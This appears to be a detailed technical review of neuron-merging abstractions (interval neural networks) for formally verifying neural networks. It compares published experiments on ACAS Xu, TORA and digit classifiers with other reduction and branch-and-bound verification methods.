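An INN is useful only if its range is tighter than the one from box propagation on the original network, which needs no merging, solver or interval weights. For an ACAS Xu network, box propagation takes about 26,000 multiplications, two for each of the 13,000 weights. Building an INN takes a comparable amount of work before the analysis starts, because it requires reading every weight once.

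Box propagation gives tighter ranges than the INN in both small cases. It bounds h₁ by [0, 1] and h₂ by [0, 0.8], which gives [−0.8, 1] for h₁ − h₂ and the exact range [0, 1.72] for h₁ + 0.9h₂. The INN's ranges were [−2, 2] and [0, 2].

If the analyst also uses box propagation on the INN, merging can never improve the result. A merged neuron's bounds contain the bounds of every neuron in its group, and the scaled hull replaces each weight with the largest or smallest one. Neither step can tighten the next layer's bounds.

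An exact method such as the MILP encoding can give a tighter output range than box analysis because it tracks how the neurons depend on the input. But it has no advantage when the input set is a box of non-negative values and every weight interval in the INN includes zero. All the merged neurons can then reach their upper bounds together, when every input is at its highest value. The MILP's output range is therefore the same as the INN's box range, which can't be tighter than the original network's box range.

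Random groups come close to meeting this condition. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, an interval between two hidden layers has a 7/8 probability of including zero when neurons are merged in pairs. When they are merged in groups of four, only about one such interval in 33,000 excludes zero.

With good groups, an INN can still give tighter bounds than box propagation on the original network. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and four hidden neurons that compute the ReLUs of x, 0.9x, 1 − x and 0.9 − 0.9x. Their sum is always 1.9. Box propagation gives [0, 3.8], because it doesn't track that the first two neurons rise as the other two fall. Merging the first two neurons into one and the last two into another gives an INN whose exact range is [1.62, 2.2], which is much tighter even though the INN has half as many hidden neurons. However, linear bounds of the kind Xu and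 colleagues compute would give exactly 1.9 on the original network, since none of its ReLUs receives a negative input here.

The box range is also easier to improve. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) describes dividing the input set into smaller pieces as an established way to bound a network's outputs. For h₁ − h₂, dividing [0, 1] into ten equal pieces and running box propagation on each narrows the overall range from [−0.8, 1] to [−0.08, 0.28]. As the pieces shrink, the range approaches the true one, [0, 0.2]. Dividing the input set doesn't help the INN in this example, because its range is [−2, 2] even for the single input x = 1.

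### Combining the two

Box propagation on the original network can slow the growth of an INN's bounds. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's soundness proof, each merged neuron takes the average value of its group, which lies between the average of the neurons' lower bounds and the average of their upper bounds. An analyst can compute these two averages from the box propagation results and add them to the MILP as limits on the merged neuron's value. The result is still sound, but only for the input set used to compute the limits. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's encoding doesn't include these limits.

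These limits keep the excess in one layer from multiplying in the next, but the wide weight intervals remain. The rule in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* avoids those too, by multiplying each neuron's bounds by its own outgoing weight. In one of its examples, three neurons have the bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Their total contribution is −5 · [0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45], which the rule adds to the next neuron's bias. An INN would give the merged edge the interval 3 · [−5, 1] = [−15, 3]. Even if the merged neuron's value were limited to [0, 0.11], its contribution could range from −1.65 to 0.33, an interval about twenty times as wide as the rule's.

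## What have the experiments on merged interval networks shown?

Merging makes ACAS Xu networks much faster to analyse, but the published output ranges are too wide to prove the networks' standard safety properties. The tightest upper bound that Lal and Prabhakar report is 26 million times the limit in Property 1. Some of the ranges they report for a control system exclude the original network's outputs altogether, which never happens with a sound method.

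Only a few researchers have run experiments on merged interval networks. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal published the first in 2019. Fateh Boudardara, Abderraouf Boussif, Pierre-Jean Meyer and Mohamed Ghazel later developed INNAbstract, a method that also merges neurons into an INN and handles some activation functions other than ReLU.

### The first experiment

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal shrank ACAS Xu networks to 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 neurons. These must be neurons per hidden layer, because a total of 2 or 4 would be too few for six hidden layers. For each size they generated 30 random partitions, built the INNs, and computed the output ranges by solving their MILP encoding with Gurobi. They report the results for one network and say that several others behaved similarly.

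Merging makes the problem much smaller, at least on paper:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Average group size | Weight intervals | ReLU patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 40 | 4,096 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 120 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 8 | 6.3 | 400 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 16 | 3.1 | 1,440 | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 32 | 1.6 | 5,440 | 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 50 (original) | 1 | 13,000 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |

The time needed to build and encode an INN rose gradually with its size. Gurobi's solving time made up most of the total and rose sharply beyond a certain size, as expected from the number of ReLU patterns. Gurobi did not return a result on the original network.

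The upper bounds fell as the INNs grew, very steeply over the first few sizes. For non-negative inputs, the MILP finds the exact range of an INN, so any excess width comes from the merging.

The upper bound varied by a factor of two between random partitions, even when each layer was merged into only two neurons. With about 25 original neurons in each group, each merged weight is the hull of about 625 original weights. Such a hull is likely to include some of the most extreme weights whichever neurons are grouped together, so these random partitions are all rather alike. The factor of two is therefore weak evidence of how much a deliberate choice of smaller groups could improve the bound.

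The lower bound was zero in every run. This isn't a useful bound, because these INNs apply a ReLU to their outputs, which therefore can't be negative. Ranges like these can only prove upper limits, such as the one in Property 1, so they can't prove Property 3, which compares outputs with each other.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal don't check a safety property. They also can't compare their bounds with the true range, because Gurobi didn't finish on the original network. Their results show how the bounds change with the size of the INN, but not how far they are from the true range.

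### The missing comparison

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that the paper had only one experiment and no comparison with existing methods, and they asked about the method's limits on real-world network sizes and architectures.

In reply, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal described the experiment as a proof of concept and agreed that only more extensive tests could show how well the method scales. They had left out extensive comparisons because merging is orthogonal to existing verification methods and can be combined with them. They also argued that the paper implicitly compares merging plus the MILP with the MILP alone, and that the combination performs better.

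If merging is an addition to other verifiers, it should not be judged as a competitor to Reluplex, but researchers can still run the same verifier with and without merging and count how many properties it proves each time. The paper's implicit comparison covers only running time, and a fast analysis is no improvement on a slow exact one if its bound is too loose to prove the property.

Merging may also have been less necessary than Gurobi's failure on the original network suggests. In 2023, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar ran the same kind of encoding on three unmerged ACAS Xu networks with very narrow weight intervals, and Gurobi took between five and ten minutes for each. Differences in the input sets, the constants in the encoding or the version of Gurobi could explain the different results. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also don't say how long they let Gurobi run on the original network.

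Reviewers who asked about precision and false alarms were told that the plot of output ranges shows the trade-off. But a plot of bounds can't answer the question about false alarms, because whether a bound causes one depends on the limit set in the property being verified.

### Tighter bounds from smaller groups

Lal and Prabhakar tested a property on four ACAS Xu networks, merging their neurons in groups of eight, then four, then two. They computed an upper bound on each INN's "clear of conflict" score using their reduction to two ordinary networks and the star set method. They ran the tests on a laptop-class processor with 8 gigabytes of memory.

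| Neurons per group | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | Upper bounds for the four networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1.2 s | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ to 3.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 13 | 2.0 s | 4.6 × 10¹² to 7.7 × 10¹³ |
| 2 | 25 | 3.7 to 5.6 s | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ to 3.3 × 10¹¹ |

Using pairs instead of groups of eight lowered the bounds by factors of about 1,900 to 9,100, but took three to five times as much computing time. The improvement was much larger than the tenfold one calculated earlier for random weights spread evenly between −1 and 1.

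The weights of trained networks are probably less evenly spread, with a few far larger than the rest. When neurons are merged in groups of eight, one large weight between two hidden layers can set the upper end of an interval that covers 64 edges, compared with four edges when they are merged in pairs. Lal and Prabhakar may also have chosen better groups than random ones.

Even so, the bounds remain extremely high. If one more refinement reduced them by as much as the whole step from groups of eight to pairs did, they would still be between 10 million and 83 million. Halving the pairs would give back the original network.

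Lal and Prabhakar report that the groups of two were precise enough to prove their property for all four networks, while the larger groups were not. The property only requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below 10¹². They cite Katz and colleagues for this property, but the limit in that paper's Property 1 is 1,500. Different units could explain the difference only if they changed the score by a factor of almost 700 million, and Lal and Prabhakar don't mention any rescaling. With a limit of 1,500, all twelve results would be "unknown".

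The true bounds could be even higher, because the mistake in the two-network reduction can make the upper network's maximum too low when a weight's upper end is negative.

An interval between two hidden layers has a negative upper end only when all the weights in its hull are negative. If positive and negative weights are equally common, this almost never happens for groups of eight, so the upper bounds for those groups are probably about right. For pairs, it happens for about one interval in sixteen. The mistake therefore most affects the INNs that Lal and Prabhakar count as proofs.

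The table also has no entry for the original networks, so it doesn't show how much time merging saved. In Bondalakunta and Prabhakar's tests, which used a different computer and slightly widened weights, star sets took between 36 and 114 seconds on unmerged ACAS Xu networks. If the original networks took a similar time here, merging in pairs would have made the analysis roughly ten to thirty times faster, but it would also have replaced a usable range with one that rules out almost nothing.

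### A network in a control loop

Lal and Prabhakar's other benchmark is TORA, a cart controlled by an attached rotor. A network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons takes the cart's state (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) as input and computes a control signal u. The next state is then (x₂, −x₁ + x₃, x₄, u).

The network's output is therefore part of its next input. If an analysis computes too wide a range for u, the next input set is also too wide, and the error can grow with every pass through the loop.

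Lal and Prabhakar merged each hidden layer into 7 or 13 neurons and compared the results with those for the original network. The times are averages per pass through the loop:

| Steps | Original: time and range of x₄ | 7 neurons per layer | 13 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.73 s, [2.64, 2.84] | 0.11 s, [6.0, 3.11 × 10⁷] | 0.23 s, [5.0, 6.8 × 10⁶] |
| 4 | 19.67 s, [3.25, 3.38] | 0.47 s, [0, 2.28 × 10¹⁴] | 2.21 s, [0, 1.06 × 10¹³] |
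| 6 | 16.86 s, [2.80, 2.94] | 0.96 s, [0, 1.67 × 10²¹] | 3.42 s, [0, 1.66 × 10¹⁹] |
| 8 | 14.29 s, [3.64, 2.84] | 1.46 s, [0, 7.79 × 10²⁰] | 4.20 s, [0, 1.23 × 10¹⁸] |

(The original range for eight steps must contain a misprint, because its lower end is above its upper end.)

The results for two steps are clearly unsound. With the original network, x₄ lies between 2.64 and 2.84, but with either merged network its range starts at 5 or above. If the cart were unsafe whenever x₄ is below 4, the original system would certainly be unsafe after two steps, but an analyst who relied on either merged network would declare it safe.

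The two-network reduction may explain the mismatch, because negative weights can push the lower network's result above the true minimum. A programming error or a difference in the starting sets could also explain it. Lal and Prabhakar don't comment on it.

Their theory gives another reason to doubt these numbers. Splitting an INN's groups should produce a larger INN whose range lies within the range of the original, but here the lower end falls from 6.0 to 5.0 as the INN grows from 7 to 13 neurons per layer.

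The ranges for four and six steps contain the original values but are too wide to be useful for controlling a cart. With seven neurons per layer, the upper bound grows by a factor of about 7.3 million every two steps, or about 2,700 per step. With 13 neurons per layer, it grows by a factor of about 1,250 per step. The original range is never more than 0.2 wide over the same steps.

Both upper bounds fall at eight steps, where the earlier pattern would have put them at about 10²⁸ and 10²⁵. Lal and Prabhakar don't explain the fall, but with numbers this large it may be a numerical error.

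The wide ranges also eliminate much of the speedup. The smaller INN is 125 times as fast as the original network after two steps, but only ten times as fast after eight. For the larger INN, the speedup falls from 60 times to 3.4 times.

Lal and Prabhakar attribute the rising times to the growing number of star sets, and wider ranges tend to cause more splits. The original network's ranges stay narrow, and its time per pass does not rise steadily.

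The researchers conclude that the experiments demonstrate the benefits of the approach, but that its success depends critically on which neurons an analyst merges. The experiments show a benefit only in speed. For TORA, the original network took less than 20 seconds per pass and gave a range precise enough to act on.

### INNAbstract

Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues (2022) introduced the predecessor of INNAbstract in *Interval Weight-Based Abstraction for Neural Network Verification*, a paper presented at a workshop on the safety of computer systems. INNAbstract followed in 2023 and was intended for verifying large networks.

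INNAbstract can shrink the ACAS Xu networks to a total of ten neurons, but the output sets then have a radius of up to 10¹⁷. Ladner and Althoff (2023) conclude in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* that sets this wide make it impossible to verify the given specifications.

They developed a competing method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but they took the figure from INNAbstract's own plots. The figure also fits Lal and Prabhakar's results, in which the bounds rise from about 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ as the number of neurons per layer falls from 25 to 8.

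If the ten neurons are all hidden ones, at least two of the six hidden layers have only one neuron left. What such a layer passes on depends only on that neuron's value and the weights chosen from its outgoing intervals. The original layer has 50 values, many of which partly cancel out in the next layer.

### Ladner and Althoff's result on the same benchmark

Ladner and Althoff also tested their own merging rule, the CORA rule, on ACAS Xu, which gives some idea of how much merging a verifier can tolerate there. The rule puts the intervals into the biases and produces a network that is valid only for the input set used to build it.

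In Ladner and Althoff's example, the reduced network kept 61% of the neurons. The average time to verify a property over ten runs fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds, including the time to build the smaller network. The verifier repeatedly split the input set along the dimension that affected the output most. Ladner and Althoff built the reduced network once for the whole set and reused it for every piece, which is sound because each piece lies inside the original set.

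A time saving of 43% is small compared with the factors of ten or more in the TORA table, but unlike those speedups, it comes with a verified property. The result covers only one example, so it doesn't show how the method performs across the 45 networks and their properties.

### A different rule for tanh

INNAbstract and its predecessor also cover increasing, odd activation functions such as tanh. A function is odd if reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output, so tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Meyer (2024), in *Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab*, outlines a rule for merging two neurons that use such a function. The merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of the absolute values of the original outgoing weights, and its incoming weights are intervals.

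For a single output, we can see why this can work. Take y = tanh(x) − tanh(0.8x). Since tanh is odd, this is the same as

y = tanh(x) + tanh(−0.8x),

which is twice the average of two tanh values. Tanh is continuous, so for every x there is a weight w between −0.8 and 1 for which tanh(wx) equals this average. One neuron with the incoming interval [−0.8, 1] and the outgoing weight 2 can therefore reproduce y. The important step is to move the minus sign from the outgoing edge to the incoming one. Without it, the incoming interval would be [0.8, 1], and the merged neuron could not produce a small enough output.

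The rule still loses the cancellation between the two neurons. At x = 1, the true value of y is about 0.10, but the merged neuron gives a range of −1.33 to 1.52. If the output is instead the sum tanh(x) + tanh(0.8x), the true value is about 1.43 and the merged range narrows to 1.33 to 1.52. As with ReLU networks, merging is far more precise when the outgoing weights have the same sign.

If the two neurons feed both outputs, the difference and the sum, then both outgoing weights are 2 and the merged network gives both outputs the same value. The original outputs at x = 1 are about 0.10 and 1.43. Each lies within a suitable range on its own, but the merged network can't produce both at once. Sotoudeh and Thakur's theorem describes the same kind of failure for their own merging rule.

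If the rule applies unchanged to neurons with several targets, it is still sound when the analyst computes a separate range for each target, as box propagation does. But as with the scaled hull, box propagation on the merged network never gives a tighter bound than it does on the original.

### Research since 2023

In slides from September 2024, Meyer describes merging as a trade-off that makes verification faster but the results more conservative. One future direction listed in the slides is to combine merged INNs with reachability analysis, which computes all possible outputs for an input set.

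One candidate is mixed-monotonicity analysis, which Meyer recommends for networks with uncertain weights. It bounds a function f using a second function g, which takes two inputs. g rises with its first input, falls with its second, and equals f when the two are the same. If x lies between 0 and 1, then f(x) must lie between g(0, 1) and g(1, 0), so just two evaluations of g give the bounds. Constructing g requires only bounds on the slope of f, so the method suits any network with continuous activation functions.

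According to Meyer, the method takes polynomial time on networks with uncertain weights and gives tighter bounds than symbolic interval propagation, which takes exponential time or doesn't run at all.

However, a better analysis can't recover the precision lost by merging. In the earlier example with h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 0.8x), the output h₁ − h₂ has a slope of 0.2 for inputs between 0 and 1. Mixed-monotonicity analysis can use this slope to find the exact range, [0, 0.2]. After merging, even a perfect analysis would return [−2, 2].

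Some newer research on merging no longer uses interval weights. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses Ladner and Althoff's rule to build a new small network for each combination of input, feature subset and perturbation radius. An INN with interval weights could avoid this rebuilding because, for ReLU networks, its output intervals contain the original network's outputs for every input. Lal and Prabhakar reuse their INNs at each step of the TORA loop, but neither they nor Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal measure how much time it would save to check many ACAS Xu properties on the same INN.

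There seem to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 that merge neurons with the scaled hull, and no independent replications of the earlier ones. Boudardara, Boussif and colleagues, who developed INNAbstract, write in *A review of abstraction methods towards verifying neural networks* that abstraction is a promising way to deal with the size of networks, but that the practical use of verification methods on real-world networks has been limited so far.

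## How does the approach compare with other ways of verifying large networks?

Other methods of shrinking a network have stronger experimental support than INNs. At least two of them have made a verifier faster while still proving safety properties, which nobody has convincingly shown for merged INNs. But the best-performing verifiers keep the network at full size, and there is little evidence that any kind of merging would help them.

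### Merging with ordinary weights

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons into a smaller network with ordinary weights, so existing verifiers can analyse it without changes. In exchange, the smaller network gives only an upper bound on the original's output for every input, instead of a range containing it. An upper bound is enough to prove properties of the form "the output never exceeds c".

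To guarantee this, Elboher and colleagues first sort the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. Raising the value of an "increasing" neuron raises the network's output, and raising the value of a "decreasing" neuron lowers it. Most neurons do some of both, so the method splits each one into up to four copies. Each copy is either increasing or decreasing, and its outgoing weights all have the same sign. Together, the copies compute exactly what the original neuron did.

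They then merge only copies of the same type. A merged increasing neuron takes the largest incoming weight from each source, so its value is at least as high as any value in its group. A merged decreasing neuron takes the smallest. Both add up their group's outgoing weights.

An example adapted from theirs has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three increasing neurons. The incoming weights are (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and each neuron connects to the output with a weight of 4. Merging all three gives one neuron with incoming weights (4, −1) and an outgoing weight of 12. For the input (1, 0), the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, so the output is 4 + 16 + 8 = 28. The merged network outputs 12 · 4 = 48.

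Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 40. A verifier finds that the merged network violates it at (1, 0), but the original network doesn't, so this is a false alarm. The method of Elboher and colleagues then looks for the neuron that the merge distorted most at this input, based on its value and its incoming weights. In this example, it is the first neuron, whose value rose from 1 to 4. Splitting it off gives an output of 4 · 1 + 8 · 4 = 36 at (1, 0). This is the new network's maximum, so the property holds for the original network, even though one pair of neurons is still merged.

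An INN gives the same upper bound of 48 when all three neurons are merged, because the outgoing weights are equal. If the weights were 1, 4 and 7 instead, the original output would be 31. The method of Elboher and colleagues adds the weights, so its bound would still be 12 · 4 = 48. An INN multiplies the largest weight by three, so its bound would be 21 · 4 = 84. Sorting the neurons also prevents the worst kind of merge, in which an INN combines neurons that should cancel each other out.

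The drawback is that each property requires a different small network, whereas an analyst can use the same INN for all of them. The method needs a single output, so Elboher and colleagues build properties that involve several outputs into the network. To check whether y₂ can exceed y₁ or y₃, for example, they add a few neurons that compute max(0, y₂ − y₁) + max(0, y₂ − y₃), which is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of the others.

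### What the merging achieved

Elboher and colleagues tested their method by running Marabou, a verifier that succeeded Reluplex, with and without merging on the ACAS Xu networks. They limited each query to 20 hours. One set of queries checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. The other checked robustness, meaning that a small change in the input doesn't make a much worse advisory overtake the best one.

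| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time alone | Median time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety queries | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |

(The medians cover only the queries that both versions solved.)

This comparison, which is missing for INNs, gave mixed results. Merging helped a lot on the harder safety queries but caused 88 more failures on robustness queries, most of which Marabou could solve in seconds.

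The abstract networks weren't always smaller than the originals. Splitting can turn the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network into as many as 1,200. In the safety tests, the network on which the verifier finally solved the query had 385 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original, including inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. For the robustness queries, the average was 104.

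They also tried two ways of choosing the first small network. One merges as much as possible, which leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer. The other stops merging when the property fails on a set of test inputs. To their surprise, merging as much as possible was almost always faster, even though it can require more rounds of refinement. Very small networks are so quick to check that a few false alarms add little time. An INN could benefit from the same strategy, but only if refinement restored useful bounds before the network was nearly back to its original size.

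### Replacing neurons that behave alike

Some methods choose which neurons to remove by running the network on sample inputs. DeepAbstract, which Ashok, Hashemi, Křetínský and Mohr introduced in 2020, records each neuron's values on these inputs, groups neurons with similar values and keeps one representative of each group. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, by Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, describes LiNNA, a later tool that replaces a neuron with a linear combination of several others.

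For example, suppose a neuron's value is always 0.5a + b, where a and b are the values of two other neurons in its layer, and its outgoing weights to two targets are 1 and 2. LiNNA deletes the neuron, adds half of its weights to the outgoing weights of the neuron with value a, and adds its full weights to those of the neuron with value b. If those neurons' weights were (−1, 3) and (−2, 1), they become (−0.5, 4) and (−1, 3). The targets receive the same amounts as before, and positive and negative contributions still cancel.

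Chau and colleagues found that LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons from image classifiers with at least 400 neurons per layer without a significant loss of accuracy. With their implementation of Prabhakar's approximate merging, which compares only weights and biases, they could remove 55%. This suggests that an analyst who builds an INN by grouping neurons by their weights alone would also miss many good merges.

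However, accuracy on test images does not guarantee safety. Chau and colleagues prove a bound on the output error, but it requires a limit on how far each removed neuron can differ from its replacement. Sample inputs can only give this limit for those samples, so an analyst would have to prove it for every point in a set to cover the whole set. Like the bound for Prabhakar's method, the bound can also grow exponentially with the number of layers, and it was far larger than the errors that Chau and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that it isn't yet very practical.

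According to Ladner and Althoff, DeepAbstract makes networks much smaller when no formal guarantee is required, but 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when formal error bounds are required.

Chau and colleagues call the work on INNs theoretically interesting but write that its practicality "has not been investigated". They overlook the ACAS Xu experiment by Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, but their criticism is mostly fair because that experiment didn't check any safety property.

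### Merging for one set of inputs

Ladner and Althoff's rule puts the intervals into the biases and gives a guarantee for every input in a chosen set. Most verifiers can handle the resulting network because an uncertain bias works like an additional input. An interval weight can't be treated this way, since it is multiplied by a neuron's value.

The method builds the small network during verification. Before each layer, it uses interval arithmetic to find the range of every neuron's value. It removes neurons whose ranges lie within a tolerance δ of a common value and adds their possible contributions to the next layer's biases. It starts with a heavily reduced network and keeps more neurons if it can't prove the property, returning to the original network in the worst case.

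Ladner and Althoff reduced three classifiers of handwritten digits, each with 256 neurons per hidden layer, to between 5% and 15% of their neurons on average. They could still verify every image in the test when each pixel was allowed to change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another test, on a convolutional network, compressing the input image as well reduced the average time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

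These reductions are much larger than the one on ACAS Xu, where 61% of the neurons remained. The input sets are probably the main reason. If each pixel can change by only 0.01, many neurons barely change. An ACAS Xu property can cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds, so fewer neurons stay nearly constant.

Ladner and Althoff's results also show which neurons their method removes. The table gives some of their figures for two networks that classify digits, each with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. One network uses sigmoid activations and the other uses ReLUs. Each pixel could change by up to 0.005.

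| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

(The percentages of images are relative to those that the original network could verify.)

Lowering the tolerance keeps more neurons in the sigmoid network and allows more images to be verified. It hardly affects the size of the ReLU network, because most of the removed neurons receive only negative inputs, so they always output zero and can be deleted without losing precision.

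*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) uses only exact reductions of this kind. Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging ReLUs whose inputs never change sign on the input set. Such a ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input on unchanged, so it can be removed without over-approximation.

An INN doesn't use the input set in this way, so it remains valid for every input. But it merges neurons that are always off with neurons that are sometimes on, and the weight interval has to cover both.

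Ladner and Althoff can reuse a small network for any part of the input set it was built for, as they did on ACAS Xu. In a test with a neural network that controls a quadrotor, they built the small network for a slightly enlarged set of states after four seconds of flight. They could reuse it in 60% of the remaining steps and used the original network in the rest. The computed range of altitudes was barely wider than with the original network throughout.

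### A direct comparison with INNs

*Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction* (Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro, 2022) compares INNs directly with other methods. It introduces GINNACER, which gives bounds for every input, as an INN does, but makes them exact at one input the analyst chooses, called the centroid.

GINNACER uses the identity max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z) to rewrite each neuron that is active at the centroid as a linear part plus a ReLU that is inactive there. It keeps the linear part of every neuron and merges only the ReLUs, provided the merged ReLU is also inactive at the centroid.

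Take the neurons h₁ = max(0, x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.6), and let the centroid be x = 1. Both neurons are active there, so we rewrite them as

h₁ = x − 0.5 + max(0, 0.5 − x) and h₂ = x − 0.6 + max(0, 0.6 − x).

GINNACER replaces both ReLUs with max(0, 0.6 − x), which is at least as large as either. Leaving out the ReLU gives a lower bound on each neuron, and including the merged ReLU gives an upper bound. At x = 1 the merged ReLU is zero, so the bounds are exact and give the correct output, h₁ − h₂ = 0.1. An INN that merges the two neurons gives the range [−1, 1].

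Away from the centroid, the INN can give a tighter bound than GINNACER. At x = 0, both neurons are off and the true output is 0. GINNACER gives the range [−0.5, 0.7], while the INN gives exactly 0.

Manino and colleagues tested the methods on an ACAS Xu network, a digit classifier, a network that detects faulty machines by sound, and part of a network that recognises people in images. They chose a centroid for each network, sampled 10,000 inputs at each of several distances from it, and recorded the widest output range. For both the INNs and the method of Elboher and colleagues, they used as many neurons per layer as GINNACER had ReLUs.

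Manino and colleagues report that GINNACER's ranges were several orders of magnitude narrower than those of either earlier method, even far from the centroid. They plot the ranges without listing the values, so readers can't work out exact ratios.

One disadvantage for the INNs in this test was that Manino and colleagues merged neurons at random, following Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, while the method of Elboher and colleagues searches for the pair of neurons that causes the smallest error when merged. Choosing the groups carefully would probably have narrowed the INNs' ranges. But the method of Elboher and colleagues produced extremely wide ranges even with a careful choice, so better groups may not have closed the gap.

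The comparison also includes FastLin, a 2018 method that computes linear bounds on the original network for a particular input set. GINNACER was about as precise as FastLin overall and more precise near the centroid. FastLin was more precise on the largest network at larger distances from the centroid. It was also the fastest method to set up, but unlike GINNACER and INNs, it has to compute new bounds for each input set.

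The small INNs took longer to process a single input than the original networks, on average about eight times as long for ACAS Xu and about 20 times as long for the network that recognises people. The measurements were noisy, and Manino and colleagues hadn't optimised their code for this task. They also didn't run a verifier, which might still benefit from fewer ReLUs. But the number of neurons alone doesn't show how much work an analysis saves.

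### How the small networks differ

| Method | Small network | Suitable verifiers | Where the guarantee holds | What its developers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INN (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal) | Interval weights and biases | Those adapted to interval weights | All inputs, for ReLU networks | Output range and time |
| Elboher and colleagues | Ordinary weights, one output | Any for ReLU networks | All non-negative inputs, for an upper bound on one output | Queries solved and time |
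| LiNNA | Ordinary weights | Any, if the error bound is added to the result | Inputs for which the error limits hold | Accuracy on test images |
| Ladner and Althoff | Ordinary weights, interval biases | Most | The chosen input set | Images verified and time |
| GINNACER | Lower and upper bounds that share fewer ReLUs | None tested | All inputs, for ReLU networks | Output width at sampled inputs |

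The methods that hold for all inputs must allow for cases that a particular property may never involve. INNs use neither the property nor an input set, so they have the least information for keeping their bounds tight.

### Verifiers that keep the whole network

Ladner and Althoff note that all the top-ranked tools in the 2023 verification competition used some form of branch and bound. These tools keep every neuron and compute bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool divides the problem into cases, for example by treating a ReLU as active in one case and inactive in the other. It then computes bounds for each case and further divides only the cases it hasn't settled.

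Many of these tools use linear bounds like those of Xu and colleagues. A simple network shows how linear bounds and case splitting work together. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

y = 2 · max(0, x) − max(0, 2x),

which is always zero. Box propagation gives the range [−2, 2]. Linear bounds narrow it to [−1, 1], because they keep track of how both neurons depend on x. Splitting the problem at x = 0 then gives the exact answer. When x is positive, both ReLUs are active and the terms cancel. When x is negative, both are zero.

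If we merge the two neurons into an INN, the incoming weight is [1, 2] and the outgoing weight is [−2, 4]. The output range becomes [−4, 8], and splitting the problem at x = 0 doesn't narrow it, because the INN can produce every output from −4 to 8 even for the single input x = 1. A verifier that can prove the property with one split on the original network therefore can't prove it on the INN at all.

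VNN-COMP now covers networks far larger than any in the published tests of merged INNs. The largest network in 2026 had about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks.

Elboher and colleagues gave Marabou 20 hours for each query, about 600 times what Ladner and colleagues allowed for an ACAS Xu problem in 2026. The problems and hardware differ, so the ratio is only a rough measure of progress. Still, a speedup over the 2020 version of Marabou is weak evidence that merging would help a current tool.

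### Could merging help these verifiers?

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, Elboher and colleagues, Chau and colleagues, and Ladner and Althoff all argue, correctly in principle, that their methods complement other verifiers instead of competing with them.

Whether the combination is better than the verifier alone depends on what slows the verifier down. In branch and bound, much of the running time comes from the number of cases. A ReLU that is always off or always on for the input set never needs a split, so removing it makes each case faster to analyse but doesn't reduce the number of cases. Many of the neurons that Ladner and Althoff remove from ReLU networks are always off. Their speedup on ACAS Xu fits this explanation, since removing 39% of the neurons reduced the time by 43%.

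A method can substantially reduce the number of cases only by merging ReLUs that can be either on or off. These merges loosen the bounds, which can force the verifier to split more of the remaining ReLUs. An INN merges such neurons freely, so it could save the most cases, but it also loses the most precision. Elboher and colleagues' safety results show that having fewer cases can be worth the lost precision, at least with an older verifier and a merging rule that preserves more information.

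A convincing test would run a current branch-and-bound tool on the competition's problems with and without merging, using the same hardware and time limits. The time spent building and refining the small network would have to count toward the limit. The main result would be the number of problems solved.

For INNs, the test should also include many properties of the same network, because reuse is their main advantage over methods that build a new network each time. If building an INN once let a tool prove 50 properties faster than on the original network, that would support the approach even if a single proof took longer. The competition already provides suitable problems, and Ladner and Manino, who have both developed merging methods, helped write its 2025 and 2026 reports.

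### Proofs that others can check

Merging neurons adds another step that can go wrong. Some verifiers can produce a proof for a separate, simpler program to check, but a proof about the smaller, merged network alone doesn't show that the result also holds for the original.

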